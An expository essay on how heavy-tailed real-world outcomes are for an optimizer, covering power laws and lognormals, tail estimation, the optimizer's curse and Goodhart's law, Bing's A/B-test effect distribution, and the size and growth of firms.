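# How heavy-tailed are the real-world outcomes an agent might optimize?

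## What a heavy tail is and why it matters to an optimizer

A quantity is heavy-tailed when very large values, though rare, occur often enough that a few of them make up much of the total. City populations are a standard example, which Newman contrasts with human height in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. The tallest and shortest adult men on record measured 272 and 57 centimetres, a ratio of 4.8. In the 2000 census, New York had 8 million inhabitants and Duffield, Virginia, had 52, a ratio of more than 150,000.

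An optimizer is any person, organisation or machine that compares options by a measured outcome and picks the one with the highest score. Examples include a company testing changes to its website, a fund choosing start-ups, and an AI system trained to raise a score. The tail of the outcomes determines how much an optimizer can gain by searching and how long searching remains worthwhile. It also affects how much damage results when the measurement is wrong.

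### Tails and exponents

The tail function of a quantity, written F̄(x), is the probability that one draw exceeds x. A draw here means one choice with a measured outcome, such as a product change, an investment, a paper or a policy. For the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the tail function falls from about 2.3% at x = 2 to 0.003% at x = 4, a factor of about 700. Between 4 and 8 it falls by a further factor of 50 billion.

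A distribution is light-tailed if its tail function shrinks at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper on the training of language models, put the second condition in symbols: e^(tx) · F̄(x) grows without limit as x grows, for every t > 0, however small. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Two heavy-tailed families matter most for real-world outcomes:

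- A lognormal quantity is one whose logarithm has a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
- A power law, or Pareto distribution, has the tail function F̄(x) = (m/x)^α for x above some minimum m. The number α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a heavier tail.

Under a power law, doubling a threshold x always divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^α, whether x is ten or ten million. With α = 2, the chance falls to a quarter with each doubling. Newman proves that no other distribution keeps the same shape at every scale.

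The tail exponent also determines which averages are finite. The mean of a power law is m · α/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. The variance is finite only if α is above 2, and in general the average of x^k is finite only for k below α. For a lognormal, the average of x^k is exp(kμ + k²σ²/2), which is finite for every k, though it can be very large.

Any sample drawn from a distribution with an infinite mean still has a finite average, but Newman explains that this average is no guide to the average of the next sample, because it depends on the largest value that happened to turn up. A heavier tail also concentrates more of the total in the largest draws. If α is above 1, the top fraction P of draws holds a fraction P^((α−1)/α) of the total, so the top 1% hold about 5% of the total when α is 3, 10% when α is 2, and 66% when α is 1.1.

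Many papers report the exponent of the probability density, which is one more than the tail exponent. For example, Newman's 2.30 for the populations of US cities is a tail exponent of 1.30, and his 1.80 for the death tolls of wars is a tail exponent of 0.80, low enough for the mean to be infinite. An exponent of 2.5 implies a finite variance if it is a tail exponent, but an infinite variance if it is a density exponent. From here on, α is always the tail exponent, and figures from papers that use the density exponent appear with one subtracted.

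All real outcomes are bounded. A company, for example, cannot sell more than the world can buy. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded quantity cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and call it effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. Claims that real-world data are heavy-tailed can only have this looser meaning.

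### What more search buys

Suppose an optimizer examines n independent draws and keeps the best. For standard normal draws, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the expected best that holds from n = 2 to 100 million: (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4. For exponential draws with mean 1, the expected best is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or roughly ln n + 0.58. For a power law, Newman derives n · m · B(n, 1 − 1/α), where B is the beta function, a standard integral. For large n, this grows in proportion to n^(1/α), and when α = 2 and m = 1 it is close to the square root of πn.

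| One draw | Expected best of 1,000 | Expected best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Pareto, α = 3, minimum 1 | 13.5 | 135 |
| Pareto, α = 2, minimum 1 | 56 | 1,772 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5, minimum 1 | 268 | about 26,800 |

Searching through a thousand times as many draws raises the best normal draw by half and the best Pareto draw with α = 2 by a factor of about 32. The Pareto figures are averages over many searches, and the result of any single search depends heavily on luck. Half of all searches through 1,000 draws with α = 2 find nothing above 38, compared with the average of 56.

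The typical best of a set of lognormal draws falls between the normal and power-law figures or exceeds both, depending on σ. With μ = 0, it is e^(σ × the normal figure). When σ = 1, that is about 26 for 1,000 draws and 130 for a million. When σ = 2, it is about 650 and 17,000, more than the Pareto distribution with α = 2 gives in either case. With enough draws, a power law's typical best is always larger than a lognormal's, but that may take far more draws than anyone will ever make.

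*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) proves that after many draws K from any continuous distribution, K · F̄(best so far) is approximately exponentially distributed with mean 1, where F̄(x) is the chance that a draw exceeds x. The next draw therefore has about a 1 in K chance of setting a record, whatever the tail. The tail affects how much a new record improves on the old one. Among Pareto draws with α = 2, a new record is on average twice the old one. Among exponential draws with mean 1, it is higher by 1 on average, however high the old record was. Among standard normal draws, the average improvement shrinks as the record rises, from about 0.3 when the record is 3.2 to about 0.2 when it is 4.9. An optimizer in a light-tailed world soon does better to stop searching and use what it has found.

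Economists have used this reasoning to explain growth. In Samuel Kortum's 1997 model, each idea's productivity is a random draw, and the economy uses only the best idea so far. If the number of draws grows at a steady rate g and the draws have a power-law tail with exponent α, productivity grows at the rate g/α. If the draws are exponential, the same growth in draws adds a constant amount to productivity each year, so the growth rate falls towards zero. Kortum concluded that steady growth requires a power law.

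Jones disputes the conclusion. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and N ingredients yield 2^N possible recipes. If the number of ingredients researchers have evaluated grows exponentially, the number of recipes grows so fast that light-tailed draws are enough to sustain exponential productivity growth. Productivity grows at the same rate as N if the draws are exponential, and at half that rate if they are normal. Lognormal draws would make growth keep accelerating.

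Kortum's account implies a constant yearly flow of valuable new ideas, each large in proportion to what came before, while Jones's implies an exponentially rising flow of smaller ones. Jones takes the long rise in patents and academic publications as evidence for his account. Steady economic growth is thus weak evidence that any one researcher's options are heavy-tailed. The combinatorial route also requires evaluating more recipes than any single agent could test one at a time. For an agent that can run a few thousand experiments, the table above is the better guide.

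### Where heavy tails come from

The simplest source of a heavy tail is random growth that multiplies. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud, 2024) starts from Robert Gibrat's 1931 rule that a firm's size changes each year by a random percentage that does not depend on its current size. The logarithm of size is then a sum of many small random terms, which tends towards a normal distribution, so size itself tends towards a lognormal. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 20%, the standard deviation of log size, σ, reaches about 1 after 25 years and 2 after a century.

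A small change to the process produces a power law. If every firm grows at a rate g and closes with probability δ each year, most firms are young and small, while a few are old and large. The tail exponent α of their sizes is δ/g, so with 5% growth and 10% closures, α is 2. Jones cites work that derives power laws for city sizes, employment in firms, incomes and wealth from similar growth processes.

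Growth that favors what is already large has a similar effect. Suppose people join groups one at a time. Each newcomer founds a new group with probability p and otherwise joins an existing group, chosen with probability proportional to its size. Group sizes then follow a power law with α = 1/(1 − p), so α is about 1.1 if one newcomer in ten founds a group. Citations and web links plausibly accumulate this way, since people find what others have already cited or linked to. But a heavy tail does not prove that they do. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) stresses that preferential growth is only one of the mechanisms that produce such distributions.

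The third source is selection of extremes, which mostly preserves heaviness that is already there. If each observed outcome is the best of many Pareto draws, the outcomes follow a Fréchet distribution, which has a power-law tail with the same α, while the best of many exponential draws still has an exponential tail. Selection can turn light-tailed draws into heavy-tailed outcomes only if a multiplicative step links the two, as when researchers draw percentage improvements and the outcome is the level that those improvements compound to.

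### A skewed world and skewed choices

In the first two mechanisms, a heavy tail builds up over many steps, each of which may be ordinary. This matters because an optimizer usually chooses one step at a time. Suppose company revenues in a country follow a power law, and a typical product change moves a company's revenue by a normally distributed percentage with a standard deviation of 1%. Across all companies, the dollar gains from these changes will be extremely skewed, because 1% of a very large company's revenue is more than a small company's entire revenue. But an agent inside one company is still choosing among normally distributed changes. The best of 1,000 adds about 3.2% to revenue, and the best of a million adds about 4.9%.

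For an investor who can choose which company to own, however, the differences between companies are differences between the investor's options. The same data can therefore describe a heavy-tailed choice for one agent and a light-tailed choice for another.

Pooling can even make light-tailed data look heavy-tailed. Moran and colleagues warn that putting the growth rates of different firms into one distribution treats them all as draws from the same source. Suppose yearly growth is normally distributed around zero in every firm, with a standard deviation of 1 unit in 99 firms out of 100 and 10 units in the last. Growth above 5 units then occurs about once in 320 observations in the pooled data, but about once in 3.5 million for any one of the 99 steady firms. The pooled distribution is still light-tailed, but it looks heavy-tailed over the range anyone would observe. Mixing firms explains only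 part of what Moran and colleagues find in data on listed US companies, where growth rates remain fat-tailed even after each rate is divided by the firm's own volatility.

To learn what an agent's actions can achieve, we need records of actions and their effects, ideally from randomized experiments, not just rankings of firms or papers by size. Skewed effects alone are not enough either, because the figures for the best of n draws assume that the agent can see what each draw is worth before it commits. A fund that cannot tell good start-ups from bad ones and backs one of a thousand at random has an expected return equal to the average of the thousand, however well the best one does.

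### Estimating a tail

The oldest way to look for a power law is to plot the data. One such plot ranks the observations from largest to smallest and shows each one's rank, divided by the number of observations, against its value, with both axes logarithmic. A power law gives a straight line with slope −α. Researchers have often fitted a line to a logarithmic histogram instead, which can give a badly wrong exponent. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, generated 10,000 draws with a known tail exponent of 1.5 and fitted a straight line to a histogram with bins of increasing width. The fit gave an exponent of 0.19, with a stated error of 0.02. A line through the rank plot of the same data gave 1.49.

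The better method is maximum likelihood, which picks the α that makes the observed data most probable. For continuous data the result is the Hill estimator:

α̂ = k / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(x_k/m)]

Here x₁ to x_k are the k observations above a threshold m, and α̂ is one divided by the average logarithm of their ratios to m. The standard error is about α̂/√k, or about 0.2 for an estimated exponent of 2 and 100 observations in the tail.

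The estimate then depends heavily on the threshold m, because real quantities seldom follow a power law over their whole range. Setting m too low mixes in data that follow some other pattern, and setting it too high leaves few observations. Clauset and colleagues choose the m at which the fitted power law lies closest to the data above it. They find that this works well with about 1,000 or more observations in the tail, but many of the data sets in this literature have far fewer.

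An estimate of α does not show that the data follow a power law, since the formula gives a number for any data. Clauset and colleagues therefore simulate many samples from the fitted power law and check whether the real data deviate from it more than the simulated data do. They then test whether the data are more probable under the power law or under rival distributions.

They applied the tests to 24 data sets for which other researchers had proposed a power law. The power law passed in 17 and failed in seven, including the fortunes of the 400 richest Americans, which Newman had earlier listed with a tail exponent of 1.09. Passing was weak evidence for a power law, because the tests ruled out a lognormal in only one case, the sizes of files sent over the web, and the power law failed there too. They found the power law truly convincing only for the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*.

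A lognormal can be hard to tell from a power law because of the shapes of their densities. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line and a lognormal is a parabola, but a wide parabola is nearly straight over a short stretch. At a value x, a lognormal has the same slope as a power law with tail exponent (ln x − μ)/σ². If σ is 3, this apparent exponent rises by only about 0.26 when x grows tenfold. Most observations in a tail are also near its lower end, which leaves few points farther out to show the curve. Of the 19,447 US cities, towns and villages in the data of Clauset and colleagues, only 580 are above the fitted threshold of about 52,000 inhabitants, and the comparison between a power law and a lognormal favors neither. Stretched exponentials, whose tails fall as exp(−x^b) with b below 1, can also look like power laws over some range, as *Probability Distributions in Complex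 Systems* (2007) warns.

For many purposes, the choice among the three families hardly matters, because all are heavy-tailed and they give nearly the same answers within the range of the data. A finding that an outcome is heavy-tailed is therefore usually much safer than a finding that it follows a power law with a particular α. The choice starts to matter when an optimizer searches beyond the range of past data. There, the best of n draws grows as a fixed power of n if the power law holds, but ever more slowly than that under the alternatives, and the past data can't establish which is correct.

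### Metric, goal and error

All of these estimates concern a measured outcome, which may differ from what anyone wants. Here, the metric is the measured outcome that an agent is told to raise, and the goal is what the people who set the metric want. The error is the metric minus the goal, so it includes random noise, measurement faults, and anything valuable or harmful that the metric leaves out. Kwa and colleagues divide the metric in the same way, and observe that optimizing it is always a mixture of optimizing the goal and optimizing the error.

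Choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose a manager compares three projects that are each worth exactly 100, using unbiased estimates whose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will average 108.5, but the chosen project will deliver 100. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, which occurs because the option with the best estimate tends to be one that was overestimated. The expected shortfall is 15.4 with ten equal projects and about 32 with 1,000. These figures follow from the normal row of the table above, applied to errors instead of values.

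The effect does not depend on normal errors or on equal projects. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The chosen project is worth no more than the truly best one, and its estimate is at least as high. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best project's, which is zero on average because the estimates are unbiased. So the expected disappointment is never negative.

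Real differences between the options reduce the effect. If the three projects are worth 90, 100 and 110, the manager picks the best one 73% of the time and the expected shortfall drops to 5.4. The original paper reported 2.2, but Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction tracing that figure to a mistake in their simulation. Errors that the options share, such as one wrong oil price behind every estimate, also reduce the effect, because they push all the estimates the same way without favouring any one option.

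Heavy-tailed errors make the overestimate much larger. If the errors in the estimates of 1,000 equally good options follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and minimum 1, shifted to average zero, the option with the highest estimate is overestimated by about 54 on average, while a typical error is around 1. This is one cause of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the goal once it becomes the target.

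Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards what one believed before the analysis. If true values have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 10, an estimate of 120 should become 110. Choosing by the adjusted estimates removes the expected disappointment, provided that the assumed distributions of values and errors are correct. Ben-Haim questions where those distributions come from. His objection is strongest for heavy tails, because the right adjustment to an extreme estimate depends on how common extreme values are, and past data are sparsest for those values.

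## Product changes tested on users: the Bing experiments

Internet companies test many product changes before releasing them. In an A/B test, a company shows the changed version to one random group of users and the existing version to another, then compares the groups on a chosen metric. Because the groups are random, the difference between them estimates the effect of the change. The largest companies run thousands of these tests a year. Their records are the closest thing available to a measured distribution of the effects of actions, rather than of differences between firms or papers.

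The fullest study of such records concerns Bing, Microsoft's search engine. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) treats each tested change, such as a new way of ranking search results, as one draw. The outcome of the draw is the percentage by which the change moved a metric.

### The experiments and the metric

A pooled set of tests can look heavy-tailed only because it mixes different kinds of change. Azevedo and colleagues therefore limited their analysis to tests of search ranking and page design. Bing's engineers had learned from years of testing that they were poor at guessing which ideas in these areas would work, so the ideas had roughly equal prospects before they were tested.

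The analysis covers 1,466 Bing tests, which lasted 11 days and included 19.4 million users on average. It includes only English-speaking users in the United States, where Bing's data are most reliable. It excludes tests that affected only some searches, such as those about basketball, and tests that compared several new versions at once. It also excludes tests that lasted less than one week or more than four, had fewer than a million users, or showed signs of a fault, such as two groups whose sizes differed by more than chance would explain.

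The main metric is session success, the share of a user's searches in which they found what they were looking for. Microsoft calculates it from users' behaviour with an unpublished formula. People at the company valued a 1% improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Across the 1,466 tests, the average measured effect was 0.001%, with a standard deviation of 0.063%. Most effects were close to zero, and a few were very far from it. The middle half of the effects spans 0.57 standard deviations, compared with 1.35 in a normal distribution. The largest effect was 1.525%, or 24 standard deviations above the average, and that one test accounts for about 40% of the total variance.

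### Separating effects from noise

A measured effect is the true effect plus sampling noise. The standard error for session success averages 0.029%, so for a typical change the noise is at least as large as the effect. Azevedo and colleagues separate the two with a model that has two levels:

- The true effect δ of each change is a draw from a single distribution g.
- The measured effect is δ plus a normal error, whose standard deviation is the standard error of that test.

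Assuming normal errors is reasonable because each estimate is a difference between averages over millions of users. Since the noise in each test has a known size and shape, the spread of the measured effects is enough to work out g.

In principle, this requires no assumption about the shape of g, but the usual estimate made without one puts all the probability on a finite set of points, so it can never have a heavy tail. Azevedo and colleagues instead assumed that δ = M + s · t, where M is the centre, s is the scale, and t follows a Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped and has a parameter called the degrees of freedom. Far from the centre, this distribution behaves like a power law with a tail exponent α equal to the degrees of freedom. As α grows, it approaches the normal distribution. The model can therefore fit heavy tails or nearly normal ones.

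They fitted the model by maximum likelihood to session success, three other short-run metrics, and two long-run metrics of how much people use Bing. As a rough check, they also plotted the 30 largest effects on each metric, in either direction, by rank and measured the slope.

| Metric | Standard deviation of measured effects | Average standard error | α, Student-t fit | α, rank plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
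| Session success | 0.063% | 0.029% | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| Short-run metric 1 | 0.045% | 0.025% | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Short-run metric 2 | 0.596% | 0.103% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Short-run metric 3 | 0.078% | 0.044% | 1.32 | 1.93 |
| Long-run metric 1 | 0.158% | 0.158% | 4.0 | 2.36 |
| Long-run metric 2 | 0.083% | 0.092% | 3.8 | 4.24 |

All four short-run exponents are below 2, low enough for infinite variance. The centre M for session success was −0.0011%, so releasing every idea would probably have made Bing slightly worse.

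The general finding is more reliable than the exact exponents. In a Student-t distribution, one parameter controls both how sharply the effects cluster around the centre and how fast the tail falls, so the many ordinary tests influence α along with the few extreme ones. The rank plot avoids this problem, but it uses only 30 observations and doesn't separate true effects from noise.

The figures also changed as the study developed. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), a short overview by four of the five researchers, uses an exponent of 1.31 for Bing. Its other figures imply that the measured effects had a standard deviation of only about 0.029%. A single effect of 1.525% among 1,466 tests would produce a standard deviation of 0.040%, so the largest effect from 2018 was apparently no longer in the data. The exponent hardly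 changed, which suggests that the heavy tail did not depend on that one test.

The study appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* as *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), with its main conclusions unchanged. A version later than the 2018 draft, quoted by the newsletter Marketing BS in *The inequality of A/B testing*, attributes 74.8% of Bing's historical gains to the top 2% of ideas. That figure is plausible given the fitted distribution. With the 2019 parameters, the top 2% of ideas would account for just under 60% of the sum of all positive true effects.

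### How much of a large effect to believe

The changes that do best in A/B tests are subject to the optimizer's curse, so their measured effects tend to overstate their true effects. How far to shrink these estimates towards what past tests suggest depends on how heavy-tailed the true effects are.

The 2019 overview compares two priors, or starting assumptions about the true effects, for a typical Bing test with a standard error of 0.0224%. The priors are the heavy-tailed Student-t with α = 1.31 and a normal distribution that roughly matches the average and variance of the Bing data. The table gives the expected true effect under each. The first two rows follow from thresholds that Azevedo and colleagues report, and the last is an approximation from the same parameters.

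| Measured effect | In standard errors | Expected true effect, heavy-tailed prior | Expected true effect, normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.054% | 2.4 | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 3.6 | 0.050% | 0.031% |
| 0.150% | 6.7 | 0.142% | 0.059% |

The normal prior shrinks every estimate to about 40% of its original size. The heavy-tailed prior shrinks the smallest estimate in the table to less than a fifth but leaves the largest almost unchanged. A high estimate can come from an ordinary change with lucky noise or from an exceptional change. At 2.4 standard errors, luck is the more likely explanation because ordinary changes are much more common. Normal noise almost never reaches 6.7 standard errors, while a power law still produces occasional exceptional changes. For very large estimates, the discount is about (α + 1) times the squared standard error, divided by the estimate, so it shrinks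 towards zero as the estimate grows. *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019) also concludes that breakthrough features need almost no discount if the tail is heavier than normal.

This changes which ideas a company should release. If releases cost nothing, Bing should release any change with an estimated gain above 0.47 standard errors, a threshold far below that of the usual 5% significance test. If a release costs as much as a 0.01% gain is worth, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors. At five times that cost, it rises only to 3.61, because larger estimates are much more trustworthy.

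### Why a heavy tail favours many small tests

Even Bing has a limited number of users to test on, so it can either test a few ideas on many users each or test more ideas on fewer users each. Azevedo and colleagues show that which is better depends on whether α is above or below 3.

Suppose the company tests an idea on n users, so the standard error is σ/√n, where σ measures how much users vary. It releases the idea only if the measured effect is at least 5 standard errors above zero. It will then catch almost every idea whose true effect is above 7 standard errors. If true effects have a power-law tail, those ideas contribute an expected gain f(n), which is proportional to

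∫ δ · δ^(−α−1) dδ, from δ = 7σ/√n upwards.

The integral is proportional to (σ/√n)^(−(α−1)), so f(n) grows as n^((α−1)/2). When α is 3, the exponent is 1, and doubling the size of a test doubles its value. When α is 4, doubling the size multiplies the value by 2.8, so the company should concentrate its users on a few ideas. When α is 1.15, doubling the size adds about 5% to the value, and running twice as many tests at half the size yields 1.9 times the total gain.

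A small test is nearly useless when the tail is lighter, because its result is almost never strong enough to outweigh the expectation that a change is slightly harmful. When the tail is heavy, most of the value comes from ideas so good that even a crude test reveals them. The full theorem replaces the cut-off of 5 standard errors with the best possible one and gives the same dividing line. It holds for small tests when α is above 1 and the average idea is slightly harmful. In very large tests, adding users helps little whatever the tail, because it only settles cases where the effect is close to zero.

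For session success, the fitted model implies that a test with 1 million users provides 75% of the value of a test with 20 million. Running 20% more tests with the same total number of users would raise the total gain by 18.5% according to the 2018 draft, or by 17.05% according to the version that Marketing BS quotes. Both figures assume that the additional ideas are as good as those Bing already tests. A preliminary analysis by Azevedo and colleagues gives some support for this assumption. In one area of Bing, human raters reject about 20% of ideas before any A/B test, but the analysis found that their scores predicted test results poorly.

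Individual cases show the same pattern. *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a 2012 proposal to change how Bing displayed ad headlines. It needed only a few days of an engineer's time, but managers gave it a low priority and left it untested for months. In another example, from Kohavi's slides *seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters*, changing a few numbers in a page's style code brought in an extra $10 million a year, although the change was hard to notice by eye.

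The advice to test more ideas holds within the range that Bing has explored, but projecting the power law much further would be a mistake. With the 2019 parameters, the best of 1,000 ideas would typically raise session success by about 0.35%, and the best of a million by about 67%. A gain of 67% is impossible if more than 60% of searches already succeed. The real tail must eventually fall off faster than the power law, and an agent with a million ideas couldn't learn from the Bing data where that happens.

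### Large effects that are errors

The discussion so far has considered only sampling noise, but A/B tests also have errors that adding more users does not reduce. If a test redirects one group to the new page, the redirect delays loading and makes the page look worse than it is. A change that slows down a site can make users appear more active because the software has more time to record their clicks.

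These faults threaten the central finding because, as Azevedo and colleagues warn, large outliers from a few faulty tests could make normally distributed true effects appear to have a heavy tail. They selected tests strictly to prevent this, but selection can only remove faults that leave visible signs. Kohavi and co-authors (2012) describe puzzling test results at Microsoft that took weeks or months to explain, and the causes also affected other experiments. Such a fault could explain why the 1.525% effect apparently disappeared between 2018 and 2019, but the later figures don't show whether that was the cause.

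Even without faults, rare breakthroughs are easy to confuse with false alarms. The same Kohavi slides put breakthroughs at about 1 in 500 Bing tests. Suppose the other 499 changes do nothing, 5% of those still pass a significance test by luck, and a real breakthrough passes 80% of the time. Then only 3.1% of the results that pass are real breakthroughs. This is a good reason to distrust a result that barely passes, but a much weaker reason to distrust an effect of 10 standard errors, which luck would essentially never produce.

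The most direct way to check an earlier result is to run the test again. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) retested four popular ideas in web design: rounded buttons, faster pages, changes to the coupon-code field, and a purchase button that stays on screen. Their eight tests had a median of 2.4 million users. All eight estimates were substantially smaller than earlier claims. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction. They think many of the earlier claims probably came from tests too small to detect realistic effects, where an estimate can reach significance only if chance inflates it.

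That is strong evidence against the claims of large gains that circulate in the web-design trade. It is weaker evidence against the Bing tail, because the typical Bing test has eight times as many users as the median replication and the Bing model already allows for sampling noise. Eight ordinary draws would also be unlikely to include a breakthrough if breakthroughs occur once in every few hundred.

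Meta's data give more direct evidence about the tail. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) uses 167 experiments in which the company later retested exactly the same change on new users. It compares three ways of predicting the retest result from the original one. The raw estimates did worst. Shrinking every estimate by a common rule, based on a normal prior, reduced the average error by 12%. The third method, which is equivalent to using a heavy-tailed prior, shrinks large estimates less and reduced the error by 21%.

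The original winners were inflated, but they held up better on retesting than a normal prior predicts. Mudd and colleagues attribute this to differences between experiments, including heavy tails. In their simulations, the common rule did even worse than the raw estimates when the true effects had very heavy tails. Random errors can't explain the pattern at Meta, because they wouldn't recur in a fresh sample. Retesting can't rule out a fault built into the changed version, such as a slow redirect, because the fault would recur.

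### Evidence from other companies

Azevedo and colleagues cite three studies of Facebook and one of eBay as further evidence of heavy-tailed effects. In the eBay study, David Goldberg and James Johndrow also fitted a Student-t distribution, using tests from 2016. Similar results from separate teams and companies make it less likely that the Bing result comes from a peculiarity of Bing's testing system. They do not establish an exponent for product changes in general, and Azevedo and colleagues caution against applying Bing's exponent to smaller or newer products.

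Other work from Facebook and eBay doesn't settle whether the effects of product changes are heavy-tailed. Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019), in *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, found that shrinkage made estimates more accurate in 17 Facebook experiments, but that would happen with light tails too. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) covers heavy-tailed outcomes among individual users in eBay tests, not the distribution of effects across changes. Those outcomes do matter for the noise in measured effects, because a few extreme users can dominate a group's average. In two of the four tests the paper presents, a better statistical method changed whether the effect looked significant. Session success is a share between 0 and 1 for each user, so no single user can distort the average in this way, and assuming normal noise is much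 safer for that metric than for revenue.

Smaller collections of tests show the same pattern of many minor effects and a few large ones. Of the 61 A/B tests in *Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* (2026), most had small effects relative to their scale, and six had noticeably larger positive ones. Shrinkage barely changed the four largest of these, but the other two came from extremely noisy tests and shrank so much that their ranking changed.

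*Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (Pananos, 2026) starts from the software company Datadog's default prior, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5%. Under that prior, a true change of more than 20% in either direction should occur about once in 16,000 tests. Pananos reports seeing estimates of that size more often than the prior implies, sometimes with fairly small standard errors.

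Effects of 20% are much larger than Bing's, where 0.1% is a substantial gain. Part of the difference is probably that Bing is a more mature product. Nielsen (2024), in *A/B Testing Paradox*, discusses a set of 74 tests with an average improvement of 0.15%, and argues that gains shrink as a company's designs get better. If so, the size of the effects depends heavily on how good a product's design already is, and a set of tests from many products will have a heavier tail than the tests of any one of them.

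Pananos suspects a mixture of this kind, in which most changes have small effects and a minority come from a wider distribution. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) also warns that pooled experiments often do not share one distribution. An agent that can recognise the promising group in advance should concentrate its tests there, and may then face a fairly light tail within that group. Bing's engineers mostly could not recognise it in advance, which is the best reason to treat the Bing tail as describing the choices an agent faces, and not just differences between kinds of product.

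### Short-run success and long-run use

Session success is only a proxy for what Microsoft wants. Bing's engineers consider the long-run metrics more important, but they base most release decisions on short-run metrics because the long-run ones rarely show a detectable change. The heavy tail also seems to vanish in the long-run metrics, which have fitted exponents of about 4 and 3.8.

One explanation is that large gains in session success do not lead people to use Bing more. A user who finds an answer slightly faster may be pleased but search no more often next month. In that case the metric has a heavy tail, the goal has a lighter one, and much of the extreme gain an optimizer finds is error (the metric minus the goal).

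But the data are also consistent with a heavy tail hidden by noise. For long-run metric 1, the standard deviation of the measured effects and the average standard error are both 0.158%. For long-run metric 2, the standard deviation is slightly smaller than the average standard error. Nearly all of the variation could therefore be noise, and the fitted scale of the true effects is close to zero. An exponent estimated from so little signal is unreliable. The rank plot for long-run metric 1 gives an exponent of 2.36 instead of 4.0, which is on the other side of the dividing line for test size. The most extreme measured effect on that metric was a fall of 2.157%, almost 14 times the average standard error, although that test may have been unusually noisy.

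Other online services have this difficulty too. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (2016) explains that the outcomes companies care about often vary so much between users that even enormous samples can be too small. Kohavi and colleagues could not measure revenue per user or completed purchases precisely enough in a practical length of time, so they used substitutes such as clicks and items added to a shopping cart.

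To measure long-run metric 1 as precisely as session success, Bing would need about 30 times as many users, or about 575 million per test. Long-run metric 2 would require about 195 million. Cutting the average test to 1 million users would retain most of the value in session success, but it would raise the standard error for long-run metric 2 from about 0.09% to 0.4%. A company that followed the advice to run smaller tests would therefore find more of the rare large gains in its metric but be less able to tell whether they served its goal.

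## Growth of firms

Bing's experiments measured changes inside one product. For an agent that runs a whole company, the closest equivalent is the company's growth over the next year or two, because differences in size between companies build up over decades.

### Firm size

*Zipf distribution of US firm sizes* (Axtell, 2001) used data on all tax-paying firms in the United States and found that the chance of a firm exceeding size s is inversely proportional to s. This is Zipf's law, a power law with a tail exponent α of 1. An earlier draft, *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (2001), gives fitted exponents for 1997 of 1.008 when size is measured by number of employees and 1.039 when it is measured by revenue. Older studies had favored a lognormal distribution, partly because they relied on Compustat, a database of listed companies. Compustat covered about 11,000 firms in 1997, with an average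 of 4,605 employees, while the Census Bureau counted 5.5 million firms.

The same draft groups firms into size classes, with firms in each class about three times as large as those in the class before. Under Zipf's law, each class should hold roughly a third as many firms as the previous one. The counts fall by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7 at each step from 14 employees up to about 265,000. The pattern fails among the smallest firms, where there were 1.03 million firms with one employee, 1.61 million with two to four, and 1.34 million with five to 13.

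Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2023), in *Heavy tailed but not Zipf*, reached a similar conclusion using confidential census data. A lognormal fits better than a Pareto distribution, and a combination of the two fits better still. In their earlier draft, *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions* (2018), the best-fitting Pareto exponent is significantly below 1. Firm size is heavy-tailed on every account, and the only dispute is over which family of heavy-tailed distributions describes it.

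A single draw from the distribution of firm sizes is the result of a firm's entire history, which no manager can choose. The distribution also doesn't show how firms grew. Axtell (2006), in *Firm Sizes*, examined a standard random-growth process and found that its fluctuations are quite different from those of real firms.

### Gibrat's model

Robert Gibrat's rule, which the first section used to explain lognormal sizes, also makes a prediction about growth within a single year. Arata (2014), in *Firm Growth and Laplace Distribution*, a working paper last revised in 2018, separates the model into three assumptions:

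- A firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size.
- Growth in one period does not depend on growth in any other.
- Growth over a year is the combined result of many small shocks, none of which dominates.

If S is this year's sales, S′ is next year's, and the shocks are ε₁ to ε_n, then S′ = S · (1 + ε₁) · … · (1 + ε_n). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

g = ln(S′/S) ≈ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_n

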